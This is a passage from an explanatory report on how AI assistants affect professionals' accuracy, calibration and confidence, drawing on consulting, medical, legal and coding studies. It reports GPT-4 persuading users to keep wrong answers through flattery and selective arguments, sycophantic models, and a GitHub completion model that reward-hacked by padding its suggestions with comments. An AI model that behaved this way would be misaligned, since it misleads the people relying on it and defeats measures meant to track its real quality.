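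The other 373 consultants studied interviews and financial data about a fictitious clothing company and recommended which of its brands to invest in. The researchers chose this case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
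| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often, yet they wrote more convincing recommendations. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored the recommendations for coherence. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. A client who judged the recommendations by their arguments would therefore have been more impressed by work that was less likely to be right. The overview of prompting did not help and may have hurt, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was only borderline.

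GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might well solve the case. The researchers also picked a task they expected to go badly, so the result cannot show how often an assistant misleads consultants. It does show that experienced professionals can do worse with an assistant than without one on a kind of problem they know well.

### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, analysed conversations in which BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's advice on the clothing case. Walsh's MIT Sloan article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, says that 72 consultants tried to validate the model's output. Stackpole's (2026) Harvard Business Review article, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a sample of 244. That may be everyone who had GPT-4 for the clothing case,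 since the two groups with GPT-4 add up to exactly 244. If so, about 30% of them challenged the model. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, counts 132 validation attempts, an average of fewer than two per challenger.

Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, which more likely came from all 244 people, at about 18 each, than from the 72 challengers alone. The challengers would have had to send about 60 each in a task that took people with GPT-4 around half an hour.

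The consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its claims, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed with it. According to Walsh, GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and analysis in support of its original recommendation. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After more questioning it used a wider mix of arguments. The researchers sorted its tactics into the three classical types of rhetorical appeal:

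- Appeals to credibility included showing its calculations, and apologising for an error while presenting it as minor.
- Appeals to logic included precise figures and comparisons that favoured its first answer.
- Appeals to emotion included affirming the consultant's view and using "we" to suggest a partnership.

This coding describes what GPT-4 wrote, but it cannot show that the rhetoric led consultants to worse decisions. Testing that would require randomly assigning some consultants to challenge a version that admitted its mistakes or defended itself more plainly. The consultants here chose whether to challenge GPT-4, and those who did may have been more sceptical or more confused than the rest. Walsh does not report how many of the 72 ended up with the wrong answer. The earlier experiment randomised access to GPT-4, so it can show that access caused more errors, but people may have made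 those errors by accepting the first answer, spending less time on the data, or giving in after an argument. If only 72 of the 244 consultants challenged GPT-4, the other 172 never saw its counter-arguments.

Other research better supports the idea that a flood of information persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human speed and message length. The experiments did not measure whether professionals gave up correct answers.

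Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the consulting study used a 2023 model and doubts that the study's business case has a correct answer. The objection about the model's age is fair. His doubt about the case is weaker, because 84% of consultants working without AI independently reached the answer the designers had marked as correct. They all worked for the same firm and may share its habits of thought, but that much agreement would be surprising if the case were only a matter of opinion.

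### Standing firm and giving way

Defending a wrong answer is the opposite of sycophancy, even if the assistant flatters the user while doing it, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. But both can lead to over-reliance. Suppose the assistant had produced the wholesaler's forecast itself, and the analyst asked whether the trend already included the promotion. The assistant might convince the analyst that the forecast was sound by showing a table of past promotions and complimenting the question. The wholesaler would then buy 2,000 cases too many, just as it did when the assistant praised the analyst's own mistake.

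More recent models often have the opposite fault. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London report from November 2026, in which researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with three false claims about climate change in 27 conversations, and only one of the three assistants gave way.

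Challenging an assistant is therefore useful only if it stands by right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose its answers are right 80% of the time, and it stands by 90% of them when challenged, whether they are right or wrong. An answer it stands by still has an 80% chance of being right, so the user has learned nothing from the challenge. If it stood by 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, that chance would rise to 92%. Challenging an assistant that concedes half the time, whether it is right or wrong, is as uninformative as challenging one that never concedes, and the user would do better to look at the data.

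### Medicine: doctors who receive right and wrong advice

Medical researchers have measured what doctors do when an assistant's advice is wrong, but they have rarely varied how agreeable the assistant is. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. It ran on Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout. The 46 participants worked in dermatology, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

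Doctors' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Every doctor answered before seeing the advice, so the study did not separately test whether a second look alone would have helped. It probably would not have helped much, because the published counts imply that no doctor went on to find the right answer in the 44 decisions where both the doctor and CORA were wrong.

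The doctors' use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | What the doctor should do | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 did (77%) | 17 of 50 did (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 did (35%) | 23 of 25 did (92%) |

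Relying on sources was sensible. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, that answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Relying on sources failed in the few cases where a source appeared to support a wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources to answers. Some doctors may have been convinced by the answer first and then judged the source more generously.

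The counts also imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of them. If they had followed CORA whenever it was right and kept their own correct answers whenever it was wrong, they would have reached 94%, the score for perfectly warranted trust. Most of the shortfall came from the 61 times doctors rejected a correct answer from CORA when their own was wrong. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times.

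Randomised trials have also found that doctors working with a model do not necessarily do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of these trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their second trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared an assistant that gave its opinion before the doctor with one that gave it afterwards. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

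Some people and models do better together than either does alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one or the model alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical model from Google. By the cardiologists' count, 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant invented details, which they usually caught, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than those of cardiologists without AMIE. When they asked about an invented detail, AMIE corrected itself, unlike GPT-4 in the consulting study.

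Wrong AI advice can lead clinicians to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were alone. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

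Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment did not use a language model, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

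The professionals who gain the most from an assistant are often the least protected from its bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit. A hospital that gave the assistant only to specialists would avoid some harm but lose most of the benefit.

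In medicine, a doctor's own opinion can make an assistant sycophantic. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines conversations in which clinicians tell the model what they think before it advises them. As the title indicates, this can improve the recommendation or make it dangerous. The main concern is that the model may repeat the clinician's diagnosis as if it had reached it independently, so a doctor who treats the answer as a second opinion would be counting their own opinion twice.

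### Law: invented cases and real ones that don't apply

Lawyers can quickly catch one common error, an invented citation, by looking up the case, but many have not done so. *The Fluency Trap Revisited*, a blog essay, cites a Bloomberg Law analysis from January 2026 that found more than 550 court cases involving citations invented by AI. That count includes only errors that someone caught, and the number of filings prepared with AI is unknown, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for any legal tool. These cases also have little to do with sycophancy, because the lawyer typically had no mistaken belief for the assistant to endorse and passed on a confident answer without opening the source.

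A real case that does not support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one. Skills4Good AI gives the example of an imaginary litigator who asks an assistant whether a clause in a commercial contract is enforceable. She doubts one of the cases it cites and asks it to check again, and it replies with three more authorities and a commentary. When she reads the case she doubted, she finds that it applies only to consumer contracts. The company sells lawyers courses on checking AI output, so it has an interest in the example, but the error closely resembles the one that misled the dermatologists. A tool that links every statement to a real judgment would prevent invented citations, but the judgment could still be on the wrong point.

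### Why assistance helps on one task and harms on another

A little arithmetic helps to explain why the dermatologists gained from an imperfect assistant and the consultants lost. Let a be the share of decisions in which the user would be wrong and the assistant is right, and h the share of those in which the user takes the advice. Let b be the share in which the user would be right and the assistant is wrong, and g the share of those in which the user gives up the right answer. Then:

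change in accuracy = (a × h) − (b × g)

In the dermatology study, a was 23.2%, h was 64%, b was 6.5% and g was 35%. The formula gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points, but the measured gain was 11.8 because doctors also dropped six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

If we assume for simplicity that GPT-4 was always wrong about the clothing case, then for the consultants a is zero, b is 84%, and the advice could not raise accuracy. The fall in accuracy from 84% to 71% means that about one in six consultants who would have been right gave up the right answer. In the group with the prompting overview, about three in ten did. By this estimate, the consultants were slightly better than the dermatologists at resisting wrong advice. They lost accuracy because they received wrong advice on a question that most of them could answer, whereas the dermatologists mostly received right advice on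 questions that they often got wrong.

The formula also separates the two faults. An assistant that always echoes the user is never right when the user is wrong and never wrong when the user is right, so a and b are both zero and accuracy doesn't change. The user loses the corrections a franker assistant would have made, which in the dermatology study would have applied to 110 decisions. The students' results fit this fairly well, since on average the agreeable chatbot left their programs about as good as they were at the start. An agreeable assistant could do further harm if it made people more confident and less inclined to check.

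A persuasive assistant instead raises h and g, so users take more of both its good and its bad advice. If h and g had both been 10 points higher in the dermatology study, doctors would have gained 2.3 points of accuracy from taking more good advice and lost about 0.7 from taking more bad advice. Persuasiveness improves accuracy when the assistant is right more often than the user in the cases where they disagree, and reduces it when the assistant is right less often. In the clothing case, a more persuasive GPT-4 could only have made the consultants less accurate.

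Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but employers have to consider how much harm each one does. The dermatologists corrected almost five wrong answers for each right answer they changed to a wrong one, so the assistant would still have been worth having unless each new error did about five times as much damage as each correction prevented. That is possible in medicine, for example if the new errors were missed melanomas and the corrected ones concerned mild rashes.

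An employer could estimate all four numbers by copying the design of the dermatology study. Staff would write down their own answer to each of a sample of past cases, look at the assistant's answer, and then give a final one. The wholesaler could do this with last year's forecasts, because it already knows how much it sold.

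## Do assistants make the people who use them overconfident?

The dermatologists in the last section gave more correct answers with an assistant than without one. That does not tell us whether they knew which of their answers to doubt. A person who works with an assistant can be overconfident in at least three ways:

- They can trust a wrong answer from the assistant.
- They can overrate their own performance with its help, for example by thinking they worked faster or made fewer mistakes than they did.
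- They can grow surer of an opinion they already held because the assistant agreed with it.

These errors can occur separately. The wholesaler's analyst might distrust the assistant's figures and still overestimate how much time it saved. Researchers have also studied the errors in different experiments, only some of which varied how agreeable the assistant was.

### Measuring overconfidence

The simplest measure compares how sure people are with how often they are right:

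overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Suppose an analyst makes 100 forecasts alone with an average confidence of 65%, and 60 prove right. The analyst is overconfident by 5 percentage points. With an assistant, 70 of 100 forecasts prove right but average confidence rises to 85%, so the analyst is more accurate but now overconfident by 15 points. The analyst makes 30 errors instead of 40, but expects only 15 instead of 35. This could matter to the wholesaler, because an analyst who is 65% sure of a forecast might ask a colleague to check it or order stock cautiously, but might do neither when 85% sure.

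An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest, and gets 70% right in each half. Their average confidence equals their accuracy, although they are badly wrong about both halves. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

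Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. In this example, the gap is 20 points in both groups, so the ECE is 20 points, while the simple measure gives zero.

Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which neither of the other two measures shows. AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

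### Longer explanations and trust in wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge an assistant's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers also calculated the models' own confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

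The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations evidently left out useful information about reliability that the models' confidence contained. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

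In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

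Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and professionals might notice flaws that these participants missed. The researchers also chose questions that covered the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Current assistants do much better on such questions, which leaves less room to overestimate them. But a better model's longer answers may still not help people spot its remaining errors.

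People did respond sensibly when the assistant expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant that sounded unsure when its confidence was low, by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's confidence in the assistant's answers then matched its accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. A lawyer or accountant given the same warning could look up the case or the figure.

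### Do people overrate their own work with AI?

In the first study in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to work on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They solved an average of 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for earlier research, and estimated that overconfidence was about twice as high with ChatGPT.

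The second study had its own group without AI, and the difference disappeared.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

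People using ChatGPT solved more problems than people working alone and knew it, but both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. The lead author's university, Aalto, titled its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which claims more than this comparison supports. The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited to use ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly.

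*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no clear effect. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test after working with or without an AI assistant. All five groups underestimated themselves, by an average of 0.93 questions among those who had worked without AI and 0.53 among those who had used an ordinary assistant. This suggests greater confidence with AI, but the overall difference between the five groups was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

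In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this kind of behaviour "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, summarises their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

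Surrender, or accepting an assistant's answers without scrutiny, is different from overconfidence. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 70% of the time, and is 70% sure of each, has surrendered but is calibrated on average. The heavy users in Fernandes and colleagues' first study solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.8, close to the result for all participants. Surrender was not associated with a much larger overestimate, perhaps because the people who thought harder about ChatGPT's answers were not much better at judging them.

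### Developers who felt faster

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how an assistant affects their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

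The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had cut that time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

The developers misjudged their speed, not whether their code was right, and others made the same mistake. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, although they had done none of the tasks. The developers' error may reflect a general belief about AI more than overconfidence in themselves. They also couldn't compare the same task with and without AI, so they could easily remember the moments when AI had helped and assume that the rest would have been slow anyway.

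The slowdown is an outdated guide to current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

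A developer who claims to be 20% faster today may therefore be right. But the speedups people report have also grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was phrased. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to build things, such as an elaborate dashboard, that would not otherwise have been worth building.

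METR could not check most of these answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The only study METR knew of that compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people and tasks was its own first trial. Nobody has yet shown whether developers' estimates are still wrong by 39 points now that the tools are better.

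### Growing surer with an agreeable assistant

Most of these experiments varied whether people had an assistant, so they cannot show what sycophancy contributes. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, varied sycophancy directly. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect.

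Greater certainty about a political question isn't necessarily an error, because the question may have no correct answer. Another of their results is closer to overconfidence. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a short chat about politics is unlikely to have made them more intelligent.

The team also found that one-sided facts accounted for the chatbots' effect on people's certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the validation might therefore make an assistant less pleasant without making its users any less certain.

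Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to answer yes whether it is asked if films are getting longer or getting shorter. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure of a forecast (odds of 1.5 to 1) and believes the assistant approves 80% of sound forecasts but only 40% of flawed ones. Approval should then double the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the analyst gets approval in two more new conversations and treats each as fresh evidence, the odds reach 12 to 1, or 92%.

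If the assistant really approves 80% of all forecasts, sound or flawed, the three approvals add no information and the forecast is still only 60% likely to be right. The analyst did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the assistant behaves. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a formal model in which even an ideal reasoner can similarly become steadily more confident in a false belief. In the model, each validation encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the assistant then validates too.

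Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts and Naveed and Fain's on policy questions also varied how much the assistant agreed with the user, but all three teams measured certainty about matters of opinion or personal judgement. The experiments above that compared confidence or self-estimates with a measurable result, such as a test score or the time a task took, did not vary agreement. Sycophancy could plausibly make an accountant overconfident about a tax calculation, but none of these studies tested that.

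### Do experience and feedback help?

Experience did little to correct the developers in METR's first trial. Their estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20% during the study, even though they were recording how long each task took. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. Familiarity with AI may make people more confident, or people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI.

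*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that novices are at greater risk, because a fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that would normally prompt someone to check. The explanation is reasonable, but the review was designed to collect negative effects, and none of the experiments in this section compared experts with novices on the same task. The METR trial shows only that long experience of a project doesn't prevent people from misjudging their speed.

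Paying people to judge themselves accurately did not help much either. Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for good estimates in their second study, but ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, compared with 3.5 in the first study. The bonus was only 50 pence, so a larger one might have worked better. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback intended to make people reflect on their own thinking. The feedback made them rely less on the assistant, but they predicted their scores about as well as people who used the assistant without feedback.

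METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made their estimates more realistic. But they may also have overcorrected, or do work in which AI helps less. If knowing about the error does help, the useful feedback is probably a measured comparison, which the developers in the trial never saw while they worked. The wholesaler could give its analyst similar feedback by recording a confidence level with each forecast and comparing the forecast with sales a month later.

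### Why overconfident users give uninformative ratings

User ratings stop being a useful measure of accuracy when users are about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. If overconfidence instead inflated every rating equally, say by 15 points, the more accurate of two assistants would still come out ahead in an A/B test.

Suppose people rate answers according to how sure they feel. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, R the average rating of right answers and W the average rating of wrong ones. Then:

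average rating = a × R + (1 − a) × W

If accuracy rises by some amount, the average confidence rating rises by that amount multiplied by R − W, the gap between the average ratings for right and wrong answers. Among the ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' second study, confidence was 86.0 for right answers and 82.6 for wrong ones, a gap of 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, an assistant that got an extra 10% of questions right would raise the average rating by only 0.34 points.

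A company with millions of ratings could detect a difference that small, but other influences could easily outweigh it. If a change of style made people one point more confident in every answer, it would raise the average rating about three times as much as the gain in accuracy would. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence in this way, whether or not the answer is right. A company that used these ratings to choose between a more accurate assistant and a more long-winded one could therefore pick the long-winded one, even though its users wanted correct answers.

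Real ratings also reflect clarity, speed and tone, which users can judge well. The calculation applies best to work that users cannot check before they rate it.

Sycophancy adds to the difficulty because users may not recognise it, as Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggested. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a user who asked a model about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply attributed the deception, in measured language, to a wish to understand the relationship. Asking users to rate objectivity as well as helpfulness might not fix this, because a sycophantic reply could score just as well on both.

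Confidence also affects how many errors people find. An analyst who is 85% sure of a forecast has less reason to check it than one who is 65% sure, so more of the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed. An assistant that made its users more confident could therefore receive fewer thumbs-down ratings without making fewer mistakes.

The same problem affects the time savings that users report. DX, a company that tracks how AI affects software teams, gives an average self-reported saving of 3.9 hours per developer per week in its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report*. That may be about right for current tools. In METR's first trial, however, developers estimated a 20% saving when the tool was slowing them down. A manager who relied on their estimates would have recorded that saving and bought more of the tool.

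## What have coding assistants shown about learning from users' behaviour?

A company that makes a coding assistant can learn whether it helps developers without asking them, by recording whether they accept a suggestion, whether they later delete it, and whether their next message is a new request or a complaint. Microsoft's GitHub and the code editor Cursor have described how they use this behaviour to train and choose models. The companies are describing their own products, and they leave out much of what an outsider would need to check their claims. But many developers publish their code, so independent researchers can examine what happens to code after a developer keeps it.

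### Acceptance rate and how productive developers felt

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested code as a developer typed. In early 2022, GitHub's researchers tested which measures of use best matched how productive developers felt. Their paper, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, linked 2,047 survey responses from users of a free preview to four weeks of their usage data. Respondents said how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers.

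Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with this average, at 0.24. The correlation was weaker for persistence, the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after intervals of 30 seconds to 10 minutes. This surprised the researchers, because a developer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it seems to waste time on both steps. They reasoned that a rough draft can be useful even if the developer rewrites it. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post on the same study, reports that developers "didn't care that much" about reworking a suggestion that gave them a suitable starting point.

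A correlation of 0.24 is weak, as it means acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity (0.24 squared). Acceptance also varied while the model stayed the same. Among users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Junior developers accepted more suggestions than senior ones. A company that only tracked its acceptance rate over time could therefore mistake a change in its users for an improvement in its model, although a randomised A/B test avoids this problem.

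Perceived productivity also doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the accepted code was correct, and ten minutes is too short for many bugs to appear. Developers can misjudge their productivity too, as in METR's first trial, where they felt faster but were slower. The study supports using acceptance rate as a rough guide to whether developers find suggestions useful, and the researchers recommend it only for "coarse-grained monitoring".

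### From accepted suggestions to retained characters

GitHub originally optimised Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub therefore began to optimise also for accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested text stays in the code.

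The two measures can rank tools in opposite orders:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Characters in each accepted suggestion | 10 | 60 |
| Share of those characters kept | 90% | 80% |
| Characters retained | 360 | 1,200 |

Tool A has the higher acceptance rate, and developers keep a larger share of the code they accept from it. But Tool B contributes more than three times as much code that developers keep. A company that judged the tools by acceptance rate would choose Tool A.

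GitHub reports that its new completion model led developers to accept and keep 20% more suggested characters and raised the acceptance rate by 12%. If the number of suggestions stayed the same, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the code on average (1.20 / 1.12). The new model also had 35% less delay. That alone could have raised acceptance, because developers can't accept a suggestion that arrives after they have typed something else.

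Counting characters instead creates an incentive to write longer suggestions. GitHub trained an early version of the model with reinforcement learning, and it began writing overlong suggestions full of comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. GitHub calls this reward hacking and now penalises unnecessary comments. It does not say which part of the reward caused the padding, but counting retained characters could easily encourage it. Suppose Tool A added a 40-character comment to each suggestion, and developers accepted and kept the longer suggestions at the same rates. Its total would rise from 360 retained characters to 1,800, well above Tool B's, without any more working code.

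*The Golden Metrics*, by Codeium, a rival maker of coding assistants, proposes counting the characters a developer accepts per "opportunity", which is any action in the editor that could prompt a suggestion. This penalises a tool that raises its acceptance rate by offering only suggestions that are nearly certain to be accepted. Padding suggestions with comments would also raise the score, although Codeium claims that nobody can game it.

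Codeium openly argues that acceptance rate still matters commercially because developers "feel" it. In its view, each accepted suggestion gives them a small burst of pleasure, while the total amount of useful code is harder to notice. Codeium therefore considers it fine to lose a little real value for a large rise in acceptance. It measures that value only by counting characters, but the same reasoning would apply to a more accurate measure.

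GitHub uses other evidence besides users' behaviour. Before A/B testing a new version, it inserts the model's suggestions into existing projects and checks whether the code builds and passes its tests. It also has a language model score the suggestions, and asks its own developers and experts in particular programming languages to try the new version. The automated tests can catch an error that a developer would have accepted, but only if someone has written a test for it.

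### How Cursor Tab learns when to show nothing

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained Tab on the suggestions developers accept and reject. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but Cursor's own write-ups use the old name.

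Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it gives an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the average reward is -0.15, so Tab does better by showing nothing. The reward Cursor uses is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

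The training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next change. A full round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject about 49 instead of 70. Unless the accepted suggestions also became shorter, Tab improved its acceptance rate by interrupting people less, with little loss of useful suggestions.

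Tab learns how likely a developer is to accept a suggestion, not whether it is correct. If two suggestions each have a 60% chance of acceptance, they get the same average reward under the simple formula, even if one contains a flaw that the developer won't notice.

### Retraining Composer every few hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, and described a way to learn from real users instead.

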